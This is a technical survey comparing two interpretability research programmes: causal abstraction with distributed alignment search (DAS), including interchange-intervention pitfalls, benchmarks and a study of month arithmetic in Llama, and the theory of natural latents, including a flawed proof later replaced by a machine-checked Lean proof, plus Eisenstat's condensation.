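The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of swaps. Suppose, for example, that a model has two inputs, X₁ and X₂. X₃ copies X₁, the output copies X₃, and X₂ has no effect on the output. Suppose also that the two inputs are always equal, so only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur.

The high-level model is a chain in which Y₂ copies Y₁ and Y₃ copies Y₂. We can match Y₁ to X₂, the input that does nothing, Y₂ to X₃, and Y₃ to the output, and every test passes. For example, on the input (0, 0), forcing Y₂ to 1 gives the chain the values 0, 1 and 1, and forcing X₃ to 1 gives X₂, X₃ and the output the same values. But this abstraction presents X₂ as the cause of the output, so on the input (1, 0) it would predict an output of 0, when the actual output is 1.

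When X₁ equals X₂, the explanation makes no false predictions, but it is still wrong about the mechanism. One could defend it by restricting it to those inputs, since networks often learn shortcuts that work on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones, and a good explanation of a shortcut will have a limited range anyway. But one reason to study mechanisms is to predict what happens on new inputs. No finite set of tests can guarantee such predictions, because two models can agree on every tested input and differ on the next one. A researcher who controls the inputs can at least deliberately break correlations like the one between X₁ and X₂.

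### Activations the network never produces

Swapping can also push a network's activations outside their normal range, even when every input is ordinary. In the invented network with three activations, the swap set h₂ to 1, although h₂ is 0 on every input. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is common.

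Grant and colleagues start with a geometric argument. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. One input gives the point (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41r from the centre. They prove that some swap produces a point outside the natural region for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also measured the effect for three popular methods, including a version of DAS that learns how many dimensions to swap. In each case, the altered activations as a group differed from the natural ones by more than natural samples differ from each other.

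This is often harmless. The difference may not affect later layers, or those layers may respond only to a coordinate's sign, so changing it from 0.3 to 2 has no effect, even if 2 never occurs naturally alongside the other activations.

In their example of a harmful case, a layer of four numbers feeds three units, each of which stays at zero until its input passes a threshold. Inputs of class A activate the first or the second unit, and inputs of class B activate none. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average difference between the two classes' activations to the activations for B. For one of the two B inputs, the answer changes to A only because this activates the third unit, which no natural input does. The experiment appears to succeed, but in that case it shows nothing about how the network recognises class A.

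The third unit can also change the network's answer when the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a signal from the surrounding context and a third class, C. With the third unit active, a signal of 0.8 changes the answer to C, though it never does so on natural activations. A swap that works in one context can therefore fail in another, and nobody can test every context.

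In their talk on the paper, Grant and colleagues say that the harm from leaving the natural range depends on what the researcher claims. Someone who claims to have found *a* pathway that does something may still be right, but someone who claims to have found *the* pathway needs more evidence. Their work also bears on the dispute about silent pathways, because Makelov and colleagues define a dormant direction as one that doesn't vary between inputs. Any swap that moves activations along such a direction therefore leaves the natural range. Researchers can look for this movement, but finding it doesn't tell them whether it matters.

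The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose adds a term to the DAS loss. After a swap, the researcher knows which high-level values the new activations h′ should represent. The average of the network's activations on natural inputs with those same values, h_nat, serves as a target:

loss = DAS loss + ε · [½‖h′ − h_nat‖² − ½ cos(h′, h_nat)]

The first part of the bracket penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction as the target. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight ε brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering the IIA. On artificial data with ten classes, a version that dropped the DAS loss and applied the new term only to the swapped dimensions reduced the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the IIA was above 99% in both cases. This version also did better when the map was trained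 on some classes and tested on others.

In the invented network, the new term would favour h₃ over the misleading direction. The natural activations for c = +1 are (1, 0, 1). Swapping h₃ gives (−1, 0, 1), at a squared distance of 4, while swapping the misleading direction gives (0, 1, −1), at a squared distance of 6. But the term would favour a direction halfway between h₃ and the ignored h₁ even more, because swapping it reproduces (1, 0, 1) exactly. The term can therefore keep activations natural without isolating the part that the network uses. Grant and colleagues also say that reducing divergence doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways are removed, and that they have no general way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones.

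### Other repairs from 2026

An average score doesn't show which inputs an abstraction fails on. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) sort the inputs into groups. They connect two inputs if swaps between them give the predicted result in both directions, then look for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. They also train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

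Li and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, which they had trained to output "true" when two conditions both hold or a third one does. At one early point in the network, the variable "final answer" had an IIA of about 0.78. Sorting the inputs revealed a large group in which the first two conditions were never both true. For those inputs, the final answer is the same as the third condition, so activations that encoded only the third condition could be mistaken for the final answer. They then added the missing variable to the high-level model and repeated the process until they had recovered the whole calculation.

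In another experiment, the language model Gemma read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by storing the statement's position. Only 24% of the pairs were connected, but the hypothesis held well for the first three positions and the last. A classifier based on the model's internal features picked out a set of inputs on which the IIA was 98%.

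High scores within a group can be misleading. Li and colleagues also studied how the model Llama stores the main language of a city. The IIA was 14.3% overall but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. A swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the language unchanged, so even a map that didn't locate the language would pass. Sorting is useful here because it shows that the map fails between languages. But it only partly answers the puzzle about X₁ and X₂, since it can identify the range where an explanation holds but can't correct a wrong mechanism within that range.

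Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with chance and selective testing. Researchers often try a few thousand swaps, watch the score as it comes in, and stop when it looks convincing. Asiaee requires them to state in advance which inputs and which swaps the score is about, and then attaches a margin of error. For a fixed number of tests n, a margin of ε with probability 1 − δ needs

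n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence therefore takes about 18,400 swaps. Other versions of the method remain valid if researchers check the score constantly and stop whenever they like, or if they concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail and reweight the results. In Asiaee's experiments, a version that adapts to how much the results vary reduced the number of swaps needed by a factor of 10 to 30. Some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support. But the certificate covers only the score. The misleading direction in the invented network would also be certified, because its IIA really is 100%.

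*Programmable Semantic Interventions* removes the need to write a complete algorithm first. IIA uses only the answer that the algorithm predicts after a swap, so the researcher needs to specify only the possible answers and a rule for choosing between them. In a multiple-choice test, the rule could be that after a swap, the model should choose the option in the same position as the one it chose on the source question. This target comes from the model's behavior, so nobody has to supply correct answers.

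With the same amount of data and training, this method did about as well as one trained on prepared answers. On science questions, it followed the model's own answers, including the wrong ones, better than a map trained on the correct answers did. This is useful for studying what a network does rather than what it should do. The method uses only linear maps because of Sutter and colleagues' result. But it still scores a swap by the output, so it has no built-in protection against silent pathways.

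### What a high score supports

A high IIA on fresh inputs is evidence that, for inputs like those tested, overwriting this part of the network will have the effect that the high-level model predicts. That may be all that matters to someone who wants to control what a network does.

The claim that the network itself uses the concept needs more support than a high score. There is a good deal of support for it in the equality networks, because their near-perfect scores came from rotations in narrow layers and the rival hypotheses about the identity of w failed. Some other algorithm might still score equally well, or the swaps might have worked partly through activations the network never produces. BERT's perfect score is weaker evidence, because the extra search found the two words stored separately.

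## How far natural latents have been carried towards use

The evidence for natural latents consists almost entirely of proofs, whereas a swapping score comes from running a network. Until August 2026, one of the most important proofs, about the link between the two versions of the definition, was missing.

### Why there are two versions

In the deterministic version, which is the one described so far, either observable is enough to fix the latent's value:

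H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0

The stochastic version requires only that once someone has seen one observable, the other adds nothing about the latent:

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≈ 0 and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≈ 0

The mediation condition is the same for stochastic and deterministic natural latents. Suppose a mirror fogs up below a certain temperature, and a person gets goose pimples below almost exactly the same temperature. Someone who has seen the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, so the temperature is a stochastic natural latent. It isn't a deterministic one, because the exact number of degrees can't be worked out from a foggy mirror, but whether it is cold enough to fog the mirror is a deterministic natural latent.

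Wentworth and Lorell (2025) explain in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that the stochastic version is easier to test for. Each of its three conditions requires two of three variables to be independent given the third. A researcher can therefore test the measured variables in a dataset three at a time, without having to invent a candidate latent.

Deterministic latents give a cleaner guarantee than stochastic ones. In a March 2025 version of their paper, which used stochastic latents, Wentworth and Lorell could guarantee only that Bob's latent contains everything that Alice's reveals about the observables. Alice's latent might also contain noise, such as the rainfall in Honolulu, in which case Bob's latent would not determine its value. If every stochastic latent had a deterministic counterpart that was nearly as good, researchers could search for stochastic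 latents and still rely on the deterministic guarantee.

### A bounty, a proof and a flaw

When the conditions hold exactly, it is easy to show that a stochastic latent can be reduced to a deterministic one. The possible pairs of observations fall into separate blocks, as the dealer's pairs of cards fall into suits. A stochastic latent is the block's label plus irrelevant noise, so removing the noise leaves a deterministic latent.

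Approximate latents don't divide so neatly. Five hundred rolls of a die give a fair idea of the first digit of its bias and almost no idea of the fifth, with no sharp cutoff in between. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that a deterministic latent nearly as good still exists. They closed the bounty four months later after proving it themselves.

In the first step of their proof, they resampled the latent by drawing a fresh value from its distribution given one observable. The new latent depends on that observable alone, so one of its two stochastic redundancy errors is exactly zero. They had argued in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that the other error is at most nine times as large as the original errors. In the second step, they improved the resampled latent until no error could shrink without another growing. They showed that the values of such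 a latent merge into blocks, much as in the exact case.

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen took up this proof to get practice with the theory and perhaps tighten its bounds. They found a fatal flaw in the resampling step after about 20 hours, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026).

The argument for that step had shrunk all the errors by making the latent show its value only rarely and a blank the rest of the time. It then treated the small KL divergences as squared distances, so that ordinary geometry applied. That works when the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities is close to one for every outcome. But if one distribution gives an outcome a probability of one in a million and the other gives it ten in a million, the difference is tiny while the ratio is ten, and scaling both probabilities down by the same factor doesn't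 change that ratio.

Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples in their own numerical tests and attributed them to numerical error. Harwood and Gillen also suspected an error at first, and one of them spent a full day checking the code for one. Their first counterexample had a ratio just above 10, against the supposed limit of 9, but they later found cases where the ratio grows without limit. In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell estimated a more than 80% chance that this was a fatal flaw for "a pretty big chunk" of their theory.

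The counterexamples refuted the step but left the theorem open. Harwood and Gillen searched numerically for a pair of observables whose best deterministic latent was much worse than their best stochastic one. The largest ratio between the total errors was about 1.82 when each observable had two values and about 1.79 when each had three, excluding a few larger figures produced when the search got stuck. They nearly had a proof for the special case of two fair binary observables, but no promising approach to the general case.

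*Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) proved the failed step with a different measure of error, Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each of two distributions with their average, so it never exceeds one bit and rare outcomes can't dominate it. But the rest of the theory uses KL divergence, partly because it adds up across independent variables.

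### The machine-checked proof

In January 2026 Harwood and Gillen guessed that an automated theorem prover might settle the problem within a year or two. It took seven months. Lorell spent about a month trying different ways of working with language models, and in August he published a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent Γ such that every latent Λ satisfies

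I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C · [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁)]

The left side is the total error of the deterministic latent, and the bracketed term on the right is the total stochastic error of Λ. The constant C was 1,771.

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, which may not be the one its author intended. In this case, another researcher had already written the same conjecture in Lean, independently and without AI, and Lorell's proof also worked for that version with a little connecting code.

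A constant of 1,771 is too large to be very useful. If a stochastic latent had a total error of 0.01 bits, the theorem would guarantee only that the deterministic one's total error was below about 18 bits. Other researchers, most of them also using language models, reduced the constant to 698, then 517, then 96, and then below 7. With C = 7, the same stochastic latent guarantees a deterministic one with a total error of at most 0.07 bits. Lorell's numerical tests had suggested a constant of about 1.84, but a computer calculation on a more elaborate pair of observables has shown that C must be above 2, so there isn't much room left for improvement. For binary observables, a factor of 2 is enough.

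A natural stronger version of the theorem turned out to be false. It would have kept the deterministic latent's mediation error no higher than the stochastic latent's and bounded only the redundancy errors. Claude Opus 5 supplied a counterexample, which a reader passed on. Let X₁ be a fair coin flip and let X₂ copy it correctly 90% of the time. The stochastic latent reveals X₁ 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 0.526 bits and its redundancy error is 0.005 bits. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, just over the limit. Every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, about a hundred times the stochastic latent's, and revealing X₁ less often makes this ratio arbitrarily large. The constant would qualify if the limit on mediation error were slightly looser, which is why the counterexample does not refute Lorell's theorem,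 which uses the sum of the errors.

There is also a Lean proof for any number of observables, written mainly by GPT-5.6. Its bound depends on the number of observables. The proof first covered only the weaker redundancy condition, in which all the observables but one must suffice. Its author later extended it to the stronger condition, in which any single observable must suffice.

The theorem is now proved, but it gives little help in finding the latent. Lorell didn't write the proof out in prose, and he still hopes for a constructive one that would show how to build Γ. One person who improved the constant doubted that the problem was particularly important for the wider research programme, compared with much of the remaining work.

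### How good a latent can noisy observables have?

The theorem compares two kinds of latent. Both may be poor. A series of essays from 2026 works out how small the errors can be at best, starting from a rule that holds for any latent and any two observables:

I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) = [I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂)] + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

The left side is the total stochastic redundancy error. The bracketed expression is the information in the latent beyond what the observables share, and the last term is the mediation error. A latent that explains the whole connection between the observables has no mediation error, so its redundancy error equals the bracketed expression.

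The surplus is usually above zero. In 1975 Aaron Wyner studied the least information a variable needs to explain a connection completely. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* applies his result to the coin flip and its 90% accurate copy. They share 0.53 bits, but any complete explanation needs at least 0.87. The extra 0.34 bits are redundancy error, which a latent can avoid only by leaving some of the connection unexplained.

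*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* solves the case of two quantities that follow bell curves and have correlation ρ. The best latent that mediates exactly has a redundancy error from each side of

½ log₂(1 + ρ)

As the two quantities become more alike, this error rises towards half a bit, and it drops to zero only when they are identical. The same half bit appears with a die or coin of unknown bias. If Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls, seeing Bob's run as well as her own doubles Alice's data. This halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her half a bit more information about the bias, however much data she started with. A longer run therefore never makes the exact bias a better natural latent.

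Leaving part of the connection unexplained helps. For two nearly identical bell-curve quantities, the best compromise has a mediation error and redundancy errors of about 0.21 bits each. These errors matter less when the two quantities share more information. With a correlation of 0.999 they share about 4.5 bits, so a latent with errors of 0.21 bits still captures most of the connection. With a correlation of 0.5 they share only 0.21 bits, and a constant does as well on that measure. The half-bit problem does not arise for concepts that take a few well-separated values, such as which of two very different coins is being flipped.

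When observers track many features of an object, the best shared concept keeps the features on which their views agree strongly and completely drops those on which they agree weakly. The series' *Introduction* therefore predicts that as the observers move apart, the concept will lose its features one at a time instead of gradually blurring. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* suggests looking for this in what neural networks learn, though the results so far are calculations.

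### When Alice and Bob almost agree

The translation guarantee assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the observables, but a person and a network never do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that the guarantee can fail badly even when their predictions are nearly identical.

Suppose a channel carries messages a million bits long. Alice is almost sure that it works and the output equals the input, while Bob is almost sure that it is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of one in 2⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, so evidence equivalent to 50 fair coin flips would persuade one of them of the other's view.

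For Alice, the message is a natural latent containing a million bits, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, the natural latent is a constant, which contains zero bits, and the error is equally small.

The example can be changed to make the divergence between Alice's and Bob's predictions much smaller than 50 bits. Suppose the channel is in use on only one day in 5,000, and both ends show whether it is. The divergence then falls to 0.01 bits, but their latents still differ by 200 bits on average.

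Some readers of the counterexample found such jumps unsurprising, since a short paper with a decisive experiment, for instance, can change how neuroscientists think about the whole brain. Others doubted that slightly different training data would make two systems differ in the way Alice and Bob do here. Both points seem fair, but the second is a hope about real systems, and nobody has yet turned it into a testable condition.

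There are several partial repairs. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, which calls this problem the main remaining loophole, points out that Alice and Bob disagree about something observable, so they could run an experiment. In the channel example, they could also choose other natural latents that still differ by about a million bits, but whose implications for the observables differ by only about 100 bits on average. A general bound of this kind exists, although it gets worse as the number of observables grows.

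In the discussion of *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, the theory's developers preferred to close the loophole by having both agents start from a universal prior, which gives every computable explanation of the data some probability and favours short programs. The difference between the agents' priors then adds to the error. This works in principle, but nobody can compute a universal prior exactly, and a trained network doesn't have one.

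### Computing a latent by resampling

Most examples of natural latents start with a guess, such as the bias of a die, and then check it. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes how to get a latent from the observables alone. The method redraws each observable from its distribution given all the others, and uses the full set of redrawn values as the latent. This construction is different from the step that failed in 2025.

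The earlier card-dealing example shows why this works. The dealer chooses a suit and deals one card of that suit from each of three packs. We can redraw the first card by checking the suit of the other two and picking a random card of that suit. Doing this for all three gives new cards with the original suit but randomly chosen ranks. The new cards carry no information about the originals except the suit, which is the natural latent.

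When no exact latent exists, the resampled one is still close to the best available. If some latent has mediation error ε_med and redundancy error ε_red, the redundancy error of the resampled latent is at most

9ε_med + 7ε_red

and its mediation error is no larger than its redundancy error allows. This means that a failed search is informative. If the resampled latent is bad enough, no good natural latent exists. The proof covers only the stochastic version, and it needs at least three observables.

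The essay includes a numerical check on an artificial system in which 24 instruments measure an unknown quantity that follows a standard bell curve. Each instrument has independent noise half as large as the quantity's spread. The calculation uses only the joint distribution of the measurements. Errors are in bits.

| Error | The unknown quantity itself | Resampled latent |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 | 0.001 |
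| Redundancy, from one instrument | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| Redundancy, from all but one | 0.030 | 0.030 |

Resampling did as well as knowing the answer. But when each instrument is treated as a separate observable, the answer isn't a good natural latent, because a single measurement gives over 2 bits less information about the answer than all 24 together. The bound also rules out any latent with mediation and redundancy errors both below 0.13 bits.

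Dividing the instruments into two groups of 12 lowers the redundancy error of the unknown quantity to 0.49 bits. This is the half bit from the previous calculation, so adding more instruments wouldn't reduce it further. The same 24 measurements give an error of 2.14, 0.49 or 0.03 bits, depending on the grouping and the redundancy condition.

Using it on photographs or text would raise further difficulties. Redrawing one patch of an image given the rest requires a model that already predicts images well, and a researcher would still have to work out what the redrawn patches have in common with the original. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* suggests looking for a variable that gives as much information as possible about each observable while keeping its own entropy low, which is probably easier to compute.

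### Proposed uses and actual experiments

The proposal for interpretability is to test a network's activations against each of the two conditions separately. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes this for a network trained on rolls of a biased die, where the first 100 numbers are one observable and the next 100 are the other.

The theorems already described imply that if the two sets of numbers are independent given some activations, those activations must encode the bias. Directions in the activations that can be estimated from either set alone might encode only part of the bias, such as how often the die shows a 1 or a 2. Directions that meet both conditions are equivalent to the bias.

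This is attractive because the researcher could find such directions before knowing what they represent. But the directions could pass both tests even if the network doesn't use them to produce its output.

There seems to be no published experiment that applies these tests to a trained network. The numerical work consists of the check with 24 instruments, the searches for counterexamples to the stochastic-to-deterministic theorem, and calculations for bell curves and biased dice. The results confirm the mathematics, but they can't show whether natural latents exist in photographs, language or the activations of a language model, because the researchers wrote down the probability distribution themselves in every case.

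In the discussion of *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, a researcher who had worked on model internals at Redwood Research proposed training two AI systems on the same prediction task and trying to match their internal structures. Redwood had considered something similar, using causal scrubbing to check the match. Sun and Toneva compare networks in a similar way, but they don't measure mediation or redundancy.

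Machine learning researchers have made more progress on related quantities. De Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026), in *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network*, built a three-channel compression system that separates information shared by several computer vision tasks from information only one task needs. Others have trained generative networks to approximate Gács and Körner's common information on pairs of artificial images with known shared features. This work suggests that learning what two views have in common is feasible, at least when someone has already chosen the views, though it doesn't use natural latents.

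Wentworth and Lorell see natural latents as a low-level tool for building the richer structures that everyday concepts need. For a simple model of clusters, they were working on a structure with two sets of latents. Each set is natural over different variables once the other set is known.

### Condensation

Like natural latents, Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation aims to specify when different minds will arrive at the same hidden variables, but it deals with many overlapping concepts at once. The essay *Condensation* explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerks keep information in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and fetch every notebook with a relevant tag. The goal is to organise the notebooks so that the clerks carry as little text as possible, whatever the visitor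 asks.

Ordinary compression aims to make the whole collection short, but someone may then have to unpack all of it to answer a single question. Condensation favours an arrangement that lets questions be answered without unpacking everything. In the example of the dealer with two packs, suppose the questions are "What is the first card?" and "What is the second card?" Each card has 5.7 bits of entropy, but together they have only 9.4 because they share a suit. The table shows how many bits the clerks must fetch.

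| Arrangement | One question | Both questions |
|---|---|---|
| One notebook with both cards | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| A separate notebook for each card | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| One notebook for the suit, one for each rank | 5.7 | 9.4 |

Only the last arrangement reaches the minimum in both columns. Its shared notebook contains the suit, which is also the natural latent over the two cards.

In general, there can be a notebook for every combination of questions. In the probabilistic version of the theory, each notebook is a latent variable, and the clerks can use the notebooks with more tags to help decode those with fewer. For a set of questions S, the cost is

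Σ H(Y_A | all Y_B where B contains A and more)

The sum runs over every latent Y_A whose tags A include at least one question in S. The sum can't be lower than the entropy of the answers, and a condensation is perfect if it reaches that minimum for every S. Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same variables match, in the sense that each latent, taken together with the more widely shared latents above it, is a function of its counterparts in the other. A version of the result also holds for imperfect condensations, with some allowance for information that has leaked into neighbouring latents.

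In March 2026 researchers at a residency run by PIBBSS and Iliad, two organisations that support AI safety research, worked out how natural latents and condensation are related. Any natural latent gives a condensation with one shared notebook and a private one for each observable, with at most twice the error. Conversely, a good condensation contains many natural latents. For any group of observables, all the latents that help determine more than one of them together form a natural latent with the weaker, all-but-one kind of redundancy. It has the stronger kind if almost nothing is shared by only some members of the group. The agreement between two natural latents is then a special case of Eisenstat's agreement theorem.

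This makes condensation the more general theory, and possibly a better fit for everyday concepts. Their example has 36 points on a plane, in four clusters of the same shape that form two groups. A single natural latent over all the points could describe what they all share, such as the shape. Condensation can also represent the centre of each group, which half the points share, and the centre of each cluster.

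They compared several models of the points. A model that generates each point from all the earlier ones is efficient for questions about the first few points but very inefficient for questions about the last. A model that generates all the points from one block of random numbers is efficient only when every point is needed. The model with separate variables for groups, clusters and shape did much better on most sets of questions.

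Even that model was not a perfect condensation, because a single point only roughly indicates where its cluster's centre is. A perfect condensation requires any one observable to determine every latent that contributes to it, so continuous quantities cause much the same trouble as for natural latents. Someone must also supply the list of questions. The essay on condensation prefers "questions" to "observations" partly because dividing what we see into variables already imposes some concepts on it.

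## Why causal abstraction led to a working method sooner

Rubenstein and colleagues defined exact transformations in 2017. Six years later, DAS could search a trained network for a proposed variable. Natural latents have no comparable method. The closest is the calculation in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (June 2024), and its published check used an artificial system of 24 instruments, not a network.

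| Year | Causal abstraction | Natural latents |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | Exact transformations, then τ-abstraction | – |
| 2020 | – | Wentworth's early essays on abstraction |
| 2021 | Interchange interventions on neural networks | – |
| 2023 | DAS, then a version for a language model with 7 billion parameters | Natural latents become the main focus of the work |
| 2024 | – | Latents calculated by resampling |
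| 2025 | A public benchmark, and a theory that covers DAS | The translation theorem, and a flawed proof linking the two versions |
| 2026 | Faster searches, and a study of arithmetic in Llama | A machine-checked proof of the link |

Natural latents are newer, which explains some of the gap. According to *The Plan*, they were the main focus in 2023 and 2024, so the theory is about three years old. In 2020, three years after it was first defined, causal abstraction had no DAS either. But if we count from Wentworth's 2020 essays, his line of work has had six years, as long as causal abstraction took to produce DAS. Causal abstraction had experiments on neural networks by its fourth year, and natural latents still seem to have none.

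### From a toy task to a language model

In the original DAS, the researcher had to choose how many dimensions of a layer to assign to each variable. For a layer with 1,024 dimensions, there are 1,024 options, and each needs its own training run. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the number of dimensions by gradient descent.

After the rotation, a variable gets the coordinates between two boundaries, b₁ and b₂. During training the boundaries are blurred, so a swap replaces only a fraction of each coordinate k:

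M_k = σ((k − b₁) / β) · σ((b₂ − k) / β)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β controls how blurred the boundaries are. With boundaries at 0 and 10 and β = 1, a swap replaces 99% of coordinate 5, half of coordinate 10 and 5% of coordinate 13. A small shift in a boundary changes these fractions slightly, so gradient descent can adjust the boundaries. Wu and colleagues shrink β during training and round every fraction to 0 or 1 for the final test.

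They tried this on Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. The prompt gave two prices and an amount, and asked for "yes" only if the amount lay between the prices. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues wrote down four algorithms that would always be right, so the answers alone couldn't separate them:

| Hypothesis | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
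|---|---|---|
| Check whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.85 or more | about 0.50 |
| Check the lower and upper prices separately | 0.85 or more | about 0.50 |
| Compare the amount with the midpoint of the range | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |
| Carry the whole range forward as one item | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The rotation had 16.8 million adjustable parameters and covered a layer of 4,096 dimensions, so DAS might appear to find structure only because its search is so flexible. The results for the two poor hypotheses are some reassurance, because the search had the same freedom with them but gained only about 0.12 over a random rotation, compared with 0.35 for the other two. The alignment also held when the inputs and instructions changed.

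Anyone can repeat this kind of experiment with pyvene, a public software library from Stanford's language-processing group. A user specifies which activations to overwrite and what to replace them with, and the library runs the altered model. The alterations can include trainable parts, such as the DAS rotation.

### How DAS compares with other methods

New interpretability methods used to come with their own tests, which made them hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark with fixed pairs of inputs and public leaderboards. Its four tasks are completing a sentence with the right name, adding and subtracting, answering multiple-choice questions about the color of an object, and answering school science questions. In one track, entrants submit a place in the network and a way to recode its activations, and the organizers test whether swapping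 values there changes the output as a high-level variable predicts.

DAS did best in this track. Features from sparse autoencoders, which learn a recoding without a hypothesis about the task, did no better than plain neurons.

DAS had an advantage, since the track scores swaps, which DAS trains on directly, and Geiger is a joint first author of the benchmark. But the organizers keep one set of test inputs private, and for the name task it contains names and objects that appear in none of the public training or test examples. DAS therefore had to find something that carries over to new inputs of the same kind. It is harder to establish whether the network normally relies on what DAS found.

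Later entries beat the early results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) attributes substantial improvements to methods that use non-linear functions during training. Given what Sutter and colleagues showed about non-linear alignment maps, it is hard to know how much of such a gain comes from better localization and how much comes from the map performing more of the computation.

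DAS is also slow when the researcher doesn't know where in the network to look, because it has to train a rotation at each candidate place. *PLOT* (2026) speeds this up by using optimal transport, a mathematical way of matching two sets of weights with the least total mismatch. Swaps in the high-level model and in the network change the same output, so their effects can be compared. The researcher records how the output changes when each high-level variable is swapped, and does the same for each candidate place in the network. Optimal transport then pairs variables with places that have similar effects, and DAS runs only at those places.

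On a multiple-choice task with Gemma, a language model with 2 billion parameters, this took about a twentieth of the time of a full DAS search and was about as accurate. On a small network that adds binary numbers, it was 3.6 times faster. Swapping the matched directions without running DAS lowered accuracy on the Gemma task by at most 3.5 percentage points.

### How Llama adds months

A good recent example of DAS is *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of Llama-3.1-8B by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities. The model answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. When the step is no longer than one full cycle, it gets 82% of the month questions right, 92% of those about days of the week and 97% of those about hours of the day.

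Earlier work had found that language models represent months and weekdays on a circle, so a model might add six months by moving six places around a circle of twelve. Researchers first used DAS to find where the calculation happens. Just before the block of neurons in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months with an IIA above 95%. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and they could swap the answer with an IIA of 100%.

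That perfect score didn't show what the model had calculated. Six months after August is month 14, which is February. Whether a part of the network holds 14 or February, copying it into another month question produces "February", so swaps between month questions don't show which one it holds.

The researchers got around this by swapping results between different tasks. When they copied the result of 6 + 8 into month questions, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the result for six months after August into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 or 114, and it never answered with a month. Over 60% of these swaps gave the predicted sum, counting the answers that were 100 too high. Even for month questions the model got wrong, 63% of the swaps revealed the correct sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October, so the model could add but had trouble turning the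 sum back into a month.

The model appears to represent the sum as positions on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the circle with period 2 shows whether the number is odd or even. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the block, carry out the addition for all the tasks. Probes trained only on ordinary addition could steer the answers about months, weekdays and hours, but the steering had to be strong, which suggests that changing these circles alone may not fully override the rest of the calculation.

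This finding overturned a reasonable guess, but it took more than DAS. The researchers also had to suspect that the model was using ordinary addition and design swaps between tasks that could reveal this. The model has 8 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026.

### Networks that researchers can open

Causal abstraction became a working method only after people applied it to neural networks, seemingly because networks are so easy to intervene on. A researcher can set a network's activations and rerun it on the same input thousands of times an hour, and DAS depends on this. Rubenstein and colleagues wrote about gases, diets and light bulbs, and nobody can set the velocity of every molecule in a gas and then rerun the same second.

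Some evidence also comes from outside neural networks. *PLOT* cites a 2024 method that uses optimal transport to match two causal models at different levels of detail. Both models are explicit, so the effects of interventions are available there too. It seems to matter that interventions are easy to perform, and neural networks are one case where they are.

But researchers working on natural latents have the same networks. The die-roll test in *Why Care About Natural Latents?* needs even less access than DAS, because it only requires reading the activations, not overwriting them. Open networks therefore explain why DAS was possible, but not why this simpler experiment is missing.

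### A score that can train the search

Gradient descent cannot optimize IIA directly, because IIA counts matching outputs and a tiny change to the rotation usually changes none of them. DAS instead trains on cross-entropy, which changes smoothly with the rotation. The high-level model supplies the correct output for every pair of inputs, so the search becomes ordinary supervised learning. Boundless DAS later used the same loss to learn how many dimensions to assign to each high-level variable, which people had chosen by hand.

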